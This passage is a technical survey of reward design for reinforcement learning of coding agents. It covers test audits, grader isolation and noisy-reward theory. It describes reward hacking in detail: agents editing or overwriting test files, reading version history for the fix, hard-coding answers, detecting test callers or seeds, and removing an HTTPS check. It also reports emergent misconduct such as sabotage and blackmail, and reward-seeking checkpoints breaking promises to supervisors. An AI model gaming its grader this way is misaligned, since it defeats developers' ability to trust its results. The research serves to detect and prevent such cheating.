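Maintainers may reject a patch that passes their project's tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, written by agents dating from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents could not respond to review comments, as a human programmer would, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what the agents could eventually achieve.

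Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to write. Grading covers whether the patch works, breaks anything else, changes only what it needs to, and follows the project's conventions. The agent's own tests must also fail on the original code, since a test that already passes there doesn't detect the problem.

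In one task, the agent has to add a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning but sent the rest directly to the standard error stream. The printed output is the same, so a test of that output would pass. But if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its text, the lines of the warning will go to two different places. The maintainer required correct use of the function for merging.

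Some criteria are blockers. If a patch fails any of them, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Good style therefore can't make up for a broken program, as it can under the plain weighted rubrics used for open-ended answers. Lu and colleagues report that the best model at the benchmark's release in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that also combines hidden tests with a maintainer's rubric.

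Using such grading as a training reward would be difficult. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks, and training uses thousands of prompts. A language model also grades the criteria for code quality, so a policy could learn to exploit its mistakes. Posterior-GRPO, one of the methods in Masud and colleagues' survey, reduces this risk by adding a learned reward for reasoning quality only when the program passes its tests. The policy can still exploit errors in the learned reward with programs that pass.

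### Matching the reward to the task

The recommendations for translation and unfinished fragments follow Masud and colleagues. The others draw on the experiments and surveys above.

| Coding task | Main reward | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained problem with good tests | All tests passed | Credit per test early in training |
| Problem with few or weak tests | Tests, after adding better ones | Reward model trained on test results |
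| Hard problem where almost every program fails | Credit per test | Static check, introduced in stages |
| Problem with no tests | Penalty for low agreement between programs | Learned verifier, checked on a sample of executed programs |
| Translation between languages | Compilation and tests of equivalent behaviour | Preference for efficient code, if it passes |
| Unfinished fragment that can't run | Similarity to the reference | Learned preference based on reference code |
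| Bug fix in a repository | The repository's tests | Learned verifier to choose among finished patches |
| Code that people will maintain | Tests as a condition for any reward | Rubric for scope, style and design |

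## Auditing and repairing tests before training

Tests make a good reward only if they accept correct programs and reject wrong ones, and many public training sets contain tests that don't. A designer can find many of these errors before training starts, because an audit needs only the tasks, their tests and reference solutions.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that in a bug-fixing task, some tests should start passing once the bug is fixed, and others should keep passing so that the fix doesn't break anything else. Dataset builders already check that the original code fails and that the gold patch passes. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this tries the tests on only two versions of the code. It can't show whether the tests would also accept a wrong patch, or reject a correct one that differs from the gold patch.

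### One weak test and its repair

Suppose a function days_in_month(month, year) always gives February 28 days, and a user reports that this is wrong in leap years. The gold patch adds the full calendar rule, in which leap years are divisible by 4, but years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The tests check that February has 29 days in 2024 and 28 in 2023. A patch that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes both tests and earns full reward, although it gives the wrong answer for 1900.

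An audit could find and repair this in six steps:

1. Run the tests on the original code, which should fail, and on the gold patch, which should pass.
2. Collect patches that pass the tests. The policy can write them, or another model can try to pass without solving the problem.
3. Run each passing patch and the gold patch on new inputs and compare the results. For February 1900, the wrong patch returns 29 and the gold patch returns 28.
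4. Decide whether the difference matters. A patch that raises a different error for month 13 is still a correct fix, because the report doesn't mention invalid months.
5. Write new tests, and keep a test only if the gold patch passes it and the wrong patch fails it.
6. Run the new tests on a correct patch that works differently, such as one that calls Python's calendar module. If it fails, the tests are too strict.

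Three candidate tests show why step 5 needs both conditions.

| New test | Gold patch | Wrong patch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1900 has 28 days | Passes | Fails | Keep |
| February 2000 has 29 days | Passes | Passes | Doesn't block this patch |
| February 2100 has 29 days | Fails | Passes | Discard |

The test for 2100 is wrong, and adding it would make the tests reject the gold patch. The test for 2000 doesn't reject this wrong patch, but it would reject one that treats every year divisible by 100 as a non-leap year. That patch passes the test for 1900, so the audit has to continue with new patches after each repair.

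Step 1 alone finds many defects. Liu and colleagues applied it to 21,099 tasks from three public training sets and removed 3,238. In 1,652 of the removed tasks, the reference patch didn't pass the task's own tests.

### How often tests accept wrong patches

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) covers 49 of the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 each issue, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and had it propose up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then removed passing patches that copied the gold patch. For each remaining passing patch, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results with those of the gold patch.

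Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them only with the gold fix. On the other 11, or 22.4% of all tasks, a patch that behaved differently from the gold fix passed. One such patch checked which function had called it and behaved differently when the caller was one of the two test functions. Another set its SSL variables only for the exact file names in the test.

| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference appears on an input the issue describes |
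|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, gold patch hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages of three runs. The rates differ greatly between attackers, so such a rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Hiding the gold patch is closer to training, where the policy shouldn't see it either. In that setting, 31% of the passing patches reproduced the gold fix, so an audit that counted every passing patch as an exploit would have substantially overcounted exploits.

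Pass rates are a poor substitute for this comparison. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But most of that gap arose because an attacker can exploit only tasks whose tests it can pass.

Rajan also examined patches that had already served as training data. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 agent runs that it had used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter coding model, keeping only runs whose patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches, all with different text from the gold fix, and found that 19.4% behaved differently from the gold fix on an input that the issue describes. Opus 5.5 reviewed these cases and judged 60 patches wrong (6.9% of the 873) and 91 harmless, for instance because they only changed the order of the results. Sonnet 5.5 agreed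 on 56 of the 60 and marked another 32 as wrong. The estimated share of wrong patches is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either model's judgment is enough.

One of the wrong patches detected the random seeds the tests used and returned answers from a stored table. Another removed the HTTPS check from a login service. The same method found that 5.4% of the patches it compared in R2E-Gym's training data were wrong, as were 2.3% in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

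No person labelled any of the training-data cases. Models from a single company wrote the scripts and did all the reviews, so they may share blind spots. However, a person read the 20 patches from Sonnet 4 that had to be compared by execution, and agreed with the scripts about which ones behaved like the gold patch. The benchmark tasks came from only two of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Comparing patches on a dozen inputs can also miss a difference in behaviour, and some patches that differ from the gold patch are valid alternatives.

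### Repairs need the same check

Rajan next had Sonnet 4 write tests to block the exploits. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) failed it. Errors included wrong import paths and assertions that contradicted a function's documented behaviour. Adding these tests unchecked to stop wrong patches from passing would have made correct patches fail.

Running the gold patch removes these defects, but not tests that pass on both the gold patch and the exploit. A model judge classified a test as blocking an exploit 92 times, and running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of these verdicts. The judge was right in 31 of the 61. In 14 others the test failed on the gold patch, and in 16 it passed on both patches. In one run, the judge marked seven of eight exploitable tasks as successfully repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

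Bugs in the audit's own code can be just as misleading. One of Rajan's scripts applied whatever parts of a patch fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. An audit should stop with an error when a patch doesn't apply in full, and count a skipped or crashed check as a failure.

Repair worked much better when each case was decided by running the code. Rajan extended the audit to more of SWE-smith's data and, for 290 of the 324 patches judged wrong, obtained a test that the gold fix passes and the wrong patch fails. The audit of 400 runs from Open-SWE-Traces cost $2.51. But repair is hard to finish. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro before its second version was released, and Sonnet 5.5 still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

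Some graders compare numbers or files with a reference instead of running a program's tests. To test these graders, Rajan corrupted the reference outputs by scaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing values. The graders for five of 40 science tasks accepted a clearly wrong output, and one gave full reward even when the requested locations were not numbers. Models trying to cheat had not exploited any of these five graders, so this method can find flaws that such models miss.

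### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the opposite error in the same benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.

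In a task from the Pylint project, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue doesn't mention. A correct fix that gives the function a different name fails at the import. In a SymPy task, the description covers one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the selected tasks. A task whose tests reject correct solutions looks hard, so choosing tasks that o3 often failed would select many with this flaw. Even if all the other tasks were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16% of the full set of 500. OpenAI's result doesn't conflict with Rajan's, because the same tests can require a function name that the task doesn't mention and accept a patch that handles only the tested inputs.

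In training, tests that reject every correct patch usually give the whole group a reward of zero, which wastes the computation. They can also reward a model for remembering details that the task doesn't clearly specify. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. Training on such a task would reinforce that recall and discourage correct fixes that use a different parameter name.

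OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists both overly strict tests and tests that check too little. Engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while AI agents under human supervision did so in 4.1%. Audits that rely on model reviewers may therefore underestimate how many tests check too little.

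Liu and colleagues checked training data for tests that were too loose or too strict. For 17,861 tasks that had passed the basic check, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B wrote plausible wrong patches and correct patches that differed from the gold patch, then scored them with the same code that would compute the training reward. It classed the tests as too loose in 30.0% of tasks and too strict in 17.6%. One task, from the image library Pillow, required a function that inverts black-and-white images. The only test used to determine the reward called the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

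Sometimes the tests are reasonable and the issue is incomplete. The agent rewrote the issue in 1,233 such tasks, adding the missing requirement without revealing how to meet it. Liu and colleagues dropped tasks whose tests required the gold patch's own implementation, because rewriting the issue would have meant telling the policy to copy it. They kept 7,500 tasks in all. A policy trained on these did better at all five checkpoints compared than a policy trained on an equally large set made up mostly of rejected tasks.

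### Whether weak tests harm training

The share of wrong programs that tests catch depends partly on how many cases they cover. MBPP, the set of short Python problems, averages 3.1 tests per task. The EvalPlus project automatically generated many more to create MBPP+, which averages 105.4. Zhang (2026) used both sets in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* to measure how weak tests affect training.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 tasks under two rewards, one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the additional, stronger tests from EvalPlus. Training ran for 400 steps with five random seeds for each reward. Zhang then scored all the policies with the EvalPlus tests on 292 other tasks. The policies trained with the EvalPlus tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Before the experiment, Zhang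 had set 1.5 points as the largest difference that would count as minor.

The weak tests did reward programs with real bugs. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, following written rules that a person had approved. Of these, 47.57% were truly wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In the rest, the additional tests rejected acceptable code, used invalid inputs or ran into time limits. Hardened tests therefore also need an audit for false negatives.

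Two results help explain why the bugs did so little damage. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained models also already produced most of the typical wrong outputs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without making the policy better at finding loopholes. The share showed no growth when two other small models were trained for twice as long, though the test could have missed moderate growth in one of them.

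The experiment can't show that weak tests are harmless in general. Training raised the policies' accuracy on new MBPP tasks by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 1.5 points would have been more than half the gain. The models were also very small, and the problems were short.

Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect on real software projects. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 tasks whose tests their audit had classed as too loose, once with the original tests and once with stronger ones. After 200 steps, the policy trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench Verified. With the original tests, the best result in 350 steps was 55.5%. However, the policy trained with the original tests looked better during training. By step 250, it had solved 40.9% of its training tasks in all eight attempts of a group, compared with 29.0% for the policy trained with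 the stronger tests.

An agent strengthening the tests could add only checks that followed from the issue or from the project's established public behaviour. Some repairs were small. One original test used `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which passes for any non-empty list because Python treats the 1 as an error message. The agent replaced it with a comparison against the exact expected list.

Most comparisons in the paper use a single run per setting, although the gap is larger than the roughly two-point difference between repeated runs of one recipe. Before training, the researchers checked the strengthened tests only on the gold patch and the original code. They later checked whether a shortcut fails the new tests, but only on 20 tasks. The gain therefore supports strengthening tests, but it doesn't show how many loopholes the new tests closed.

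Two differences between the experiments could explain their results. Liu and colleagues' audit had found the tests too loose for every task in their experiment, while Zhang detected this problem in only 77 of 250 training tasks. Liu and colleagues' policy also had much more room to improve, since it started at 47.4%. Weak tests probably do more harm when they affect most of the training set and the policy is still improving quickly.

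Results on competition problems lie in between. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues had a model write one program to generate test inputs and another to check them against the limits in the problem statement. A known correct solution then computed the expected outputs, so the model couldn't get those wrong. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the programs, the resulting tests caught 95.6% of a set of model-written wrong solutions, compared with 89.3% for the original tests. Training four 7-billion-parameter models with the new tests gave average scores 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than training with the original ones.

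Ye and colleagues found that weak tests can also hold back training by giving nearly every solution full reward. On 10,000 random problems from the dataset KodCode, the reward quickly approached 1, which left GRPO almost no differences in reward within a group to learn from. The average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct fell from 57.2 to 56.7. Removing easy problems and those with few tests raised it to 57.7, and adding generated tests raised it to 58.8.

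Test repair can focus on the tasks most likely to reward incorrect programs. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the starting model and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the additional ones. This share predicted where false positives would earn reward during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the rewarded false positives. A designer without a stronger set of tests could apply the same idea by running a sample of passing programs and comparing their outputs with the reference solution's.

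### Using generated tests as the reward

A model can also write the tests without seeing a correct program. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the ReasonFlux-Coder models to write both programs and tests. For each problem, a model wrote 16 of each, and the researchers ran every program on every test. If all the correct programs passed a test, its reward was the number of wrong programs that failed it. If any correct program failed it, the test received a penalty equal to the number of wrong programs that passed it.

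With six correct and ten wrong programs, a test that accepts all six correct ones and rejects seven wrong ones gets a reward of +7. A test that rejects one correct program and accepts three wrong ones gets −3. Rewarding tests only for accepting correct programs would encourage trivial tests that every program passes.

The analysis behind this reward scores a program by the number of generated tests it passes. Let p_u be the share of generated tests that are correct, p₀₁ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p₀₀ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. Correct programs outscore wrong ones, given enough tests, if

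$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00} > 0$$

Suppose 80% of the tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones. Then μ = 0.48 − 0.02 = 0.46, so correct programs still score higher on average than wrong ones. Requiring a program to pass every test would not work, because a single incorrect test would make a correct program fail, and the chance that 16 such tests are all correct is only 2.8%. The formula assumes independent mistakes, but tests from one model may all share the same misreading of the problem.

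Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps using tests from the 4-billion-parameter version of the test writer. They report improvements comparable to those from training with the datasets' own tests. However, the test writer had learned from problems with known correct tests. The result suggests that a limited set of good tests can help produce rewards for more problems, but not that training can do without them.

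Between 65.8% and 86.8% of this model's tests were correct, depending on the benchmark. Of the repair tests in Rajan's audit that gave a clear result, only 38% passed on the gold patch. Rajan's test writer was not specially trained for the task and had to write tests that ran inside large projects, whereas Wang and colleagues' tests were for self-contained problems. Where a reference solution exists, removing incorrect tests by running each generated test on it takes little compute.

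### Continuing the audit during training

No audit before training can anticipate every program that the policy will write. In Zhang's experiment, programs written during training revealed weak tests in 74 tasks that the initial sample had classed as clean. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a much larger run in which the team audited its tasks before launch and then kept checking them against the policy's rollouts. It reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during the run. Some defects were basic, such as empty problem descriptions in R2E-Gym and 982 tasks in another set that lacked the reference programs they needed. Step 1 should catch the missing programs, but finding empty descriptions takes a separate check of the task text.

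## Keeping the model from tampering with its grader

Stronger tests help only if the policy can't change them. One more test would have stopped the leap-year patch, but a policy that can write to the test file could remove that test. It could also pass without changing the tests if it can read the expected answers. Adding tests fixes neither problem, so the designer has to restrict what the policy can read and change.

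### How a policy gets at the grader

A coding agent can usually run commands and read and edit files, so it can get reward it hasn't earned in several ways. It can alter the tests or the scoring program, find the reference fix in the project's version history, forge the result that the grader reads, or stop the tests from running. Before adding defences, *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that agents read the version history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. Some of these actions have legitimate uses in programming, but they make the reward unreliable whatever the agent's reason.

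The training system can also reveal answers by accident. In *Avalon-M1*, 60 of the fixes dealt with feedback, metadata or error messages that contained the gold answer, the rubric or the names of hidden tests.

### Cheating learned before reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a policy on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few dishonest solutions in that data matter. Its task gives the policy some numbers and a target, and asks for an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. With 2, 5 and 9 and a target of 19, a correct answer is 2 × 5 + 9. The policy can edit both the problem file and the test file. If it changes the target to 16 and answers 2 + 5 + 9, the test passes and the proxy reward is 1. The true reward, computed from the original numbers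 and target, is 0.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test. About 1.2% of these solutions had passed by cheating, so filtering by test result couldn't remove them.

The fine-tuned models rarely cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 96.3% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. But Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% after fine-tuning on a smaller set of 2,000 solutions, 100 of them dishonest. The share of dishonest examples therefore seems to matter more than their number, at least for small models.

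The cheating also spread to other tasks. On the programming problems in HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models some of the tests and had GPT-5-nano look for cheating among the programs that passed them. It flagged 3% of these programs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any training and 38% after reinforcement learning on the number puzzles. The model had learned to override the test on the puzzles, but on HumanEval it cheated by hard-coding answers to the visible tests. GPT-5-nano's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, so these rates are approximate.

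Removing the dishonest solutions before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning and produced the highest true reward of any condition, about 0.78. Instructions not to modify the tests also reduced cheating, but they badly hurt task performance, and the stricter version brought the true reward to zero.

Reducing the reward for cheating preserved performance better, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. GRPO's arithmetic may explain why. Suppose a group has one correct solution, one cheat and two failures. If the cheat gets a reward of 0.75, that is above the group mean of 0.44, so training reinforces it. If it gets 0.25, that is below the mean of 0.31, so training discourages it. But in a group without a correct solution, even a reward of 0.25 gives the cheat the same advantage as a full reward, as happened with the program that always printed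 "NO".

### Attempts that fail, recede and return

Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that cheating can nearly disappear early in training and then return. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems and let the policy overwrite the test function but didn't instruct it to. The reward was 0.5 for a program that compiled, plus another 3 if it passed all the tests.

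From the first training step, the policy tried to rewrite the tests in many rollouts, but the replacement tests still contained real checks, which its own programs failed. After about 10 steps, it mostly wrote honest solutions, but these seldom solved the problems. After about step 25, it went back to rewriting the tests, this time with tests that always passed. This happened with both models in all five random seeds. A period without tampering early in a run is therefore weak evidence that the policy won't cheat later.

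The models seem to return to cheating because they earn too little reward from solving problems honestly. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still went back to cheating. Limiting how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update made both models return to cheating sooner.

Wu and Tang's remedy uses the policy's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether the speaker takes a shortcut. In one pair, the first speaker closes support tickets without fixing anything to raise a score, and the second fixes the problem. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a "shortcut direction" d. Each rollout's activations h_i then get a score, h_i · d, which the method standardises within the group to give z_i. When z_i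 is above zero, the reward becomes

$$r'_i = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Rollouts with lower scores keep their reward. GRPO computes the advantages afterwards, so rollouts that match the shortcut direction get lower ones.

With α at 2, as in the main experiments, a cheating program with a reward of 3.5 and a z of 1 ends up with −1.6. Because σ(z) is above 0.5 for every positive z, an honest, correct program with an above-average shortcut score would lose its reward too.

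The table shows the results in percent. Wu and Tang measured cheating with the test function writable, and pass@1 on LeetCode with it protected.

| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: pass@1 | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writable tests, no remedy | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Shortcut direction suppressed during generation | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
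| Penalty from a model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Lower advantage for shortcut scores | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Protected tests, no remedy | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The remedy beat the other methods that left the tests writable, and it also worked on two Qwen3 models. But protecting the tests worked much better than any of these methods. Wu and Tang say that restricting permissions is generally simpler, and present the writable tests as a way to study cheating. Their method would be more useful against exploits that permissions can't block, but they didn't test it on those.

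A penalty that depends on a detector must also be large enough to make up for the cheats the detector misses. Under Wu and Tang's reward, an honest program that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5. If a detector catches 90% of cheats and removes the 3 points they got for passing, cheating earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, still more than an honest failure. The deduction would have to exceed 3.33 points for cheating to earn less.

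### Testing a hardened environment

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much isolation reduces cheating by agents after training. Thirteen models worked on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The ordinary environment kept grading scripts and metadata in the agent's workspace, as is common practice. In one task, o3 found a metadata file with the answers and copied them instead of searching the log.

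| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Less file access | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with strict parsing and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four defences | 0.8% |

Task success barely changed, from 83.2% in the ordinary environment to 82.8% with all four defences. The defences seem to block different exploits, since no single defence came close to the combined result. Part of the drop in exploits is automatic, because an agent can't misuse a file that is no longer there. The benchmark didn't train any policies, and over long training a policy could find weaknesses that a finished model misses in a single attempt.

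Every model cheated more on harder tasks, even though the available exploits stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that cheating returns when honest reward is scarce. Designers should therefore test the isolation on the hardest tasks in the training set.

### Why developers worry about more than accuracy

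A policy that learns to cheat on tests may also behave worse in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found this in 2025. After learning to exploit coding environments, their models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* adds that the experiment used Anthropic's production environments and trained the models on synthetic documents.

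Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect by training Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and a prompt that hinted at the available exploits. As cheating became common, the model showed more misconduct in tests such as a scenario where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such change.

The effect depended on how the training prompt presented cheating. When the prompt described exploiting the tests as acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting, the policy still cheated, but its misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same attitude in advance with about 56,000 synthetic documents. The resulting models described reward hacking more favourably, but after learning to cheat they became more misaligned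 than models that had not been given the documents.

Other attempts found weaker effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises their result as consistent reward hacking but inconsistent misalignment across models and runs. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha, Black and Bloom also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The RL-only study found no misaligned behaviour, but successful hacking was also very rare, so it is weak evidence about policies that cheat often. Training on an exploitable grader therefore risks wider misconduct but is not certain to cause it.

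A policy may also learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, even against its developer's wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking policy and an honest one behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on synthetic documents that gave the grader and the developer opposite preferences, with the preferences swapped between copies. The documents described only these preferences, not how a model should respond.

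They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
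| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. A similar gap appeared in a task about falsifying reports. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also grew on average during training, although the evidence was mixed for two of the four main test sets. These results come from one training run and mostly short tasks.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, they changed which of two ways of writing a list the grader was said to prefer. This shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's choices by 33 percentage points on average, and those of the version that had learned to cheat by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Preventing tampering may therefore limit reward-seeking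 but might not eliminate it, since a policy can learn to produce what a grader rewards even when it can't alter the grader.

### A checklist for isolating the grader

1. **Remove the answers.** Delete later commits and leftover files that could reveal the fix, as in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).
2. **Limit the network.** *sudo L7* (2026) allows connections only to the model's own servers. *Avalon-M1* notes that blocking the network can also limit what an agent is able to do, so some tasks need selected exceptions.
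3. **Add the hidden tests last.** *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a checker that enters the sandbox only after the agent has exited.
4. **Grade a clean copy.** Apply only the policy's source changes in a fresh sandbox, as in *One to More, More to One* (2026). If grading has to use the original sandbox, first stop any processes that the agent left running.
5. **Protect the result.** Take the grade directly from the grader's output, not from a file that the policy could have written.
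6. **Handle failed tests correctly.** *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives zero reward if the build fails or some tests don't run. If the environment was broken before the policy started, discard the rollout instead.
7. **Try to cheat.** *Signed RL Environments* (2026) uses scripted cheats that must score zero, repeat runs that must agree, and probes of what the agent can reach.
8. **Run honest solutions too.** The *Avalon-M1* team made 23 fixes for problems such as defences that blocked honest builds and output limits that hid results.

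## Predicting what a reward error will do to training

A policy that can't tamper with its grader still trains on the grader's mistakes. Random mistakes, which depend only on whether the response is correct, mostly slow training down. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce, training can stall or destroy an ability the policy already had. A designer who measures the grader's errors beforehand can roughly predict their effect, but the prediction has to account for whether the errors follow such a pattern as well as how many there are.

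### Random errors and the strength of the signal

Suppose a verifier accepts each wrong response with probability ρ⁺ and rejects each correct one with probability ρ⁻, whatever else is true of the response. A correct response then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average, and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, is Youden's index J, so the expected noisy reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

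where r* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant ρ⁺ and leaves the part scaled by J. It then divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If a share a of the responses is correct, the observed pass rate q and the standard deviation s are

$$q = \rho^+ + J a, \qquad s = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

In a large group, the average advantage of correct responses therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by J/s.

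If a policy solves 25% of its problems and the verifier has a 20% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, J is 0.7. Out of 1,000 responses, the verifier accepts 225 of the 250 correct ones and 150 of the 750 wrong ones, so the observed pass rate is 37.5% and 40% of the rewarded responses are wrong. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.484, so the gap is 0.7 / 0.484 = 1.45, compared with 1 / 0.433 = 2.31 for a perfect verifier.

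Training still moves in the right direction because most wrong responses get no reward. Each rewarded response gets an advantage of +1.29 and each unrewarded one gets −0.77. The average advantage is +1.08 for correct responses and −0.36 for wrong ones. The policy learns about 63% as fast as it would with a perfect verifier.

### Three regimes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to predict the course of a whole training run. They treat each prompt as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering it, and follow the probability p that the policy picks a wrong one. In the simplest case, with a learning rate of η,

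$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and if it is zero, the policy only drifts. As Rad and colleagues point out, noise that leaves J positive changes how long training takes but not where it ends.

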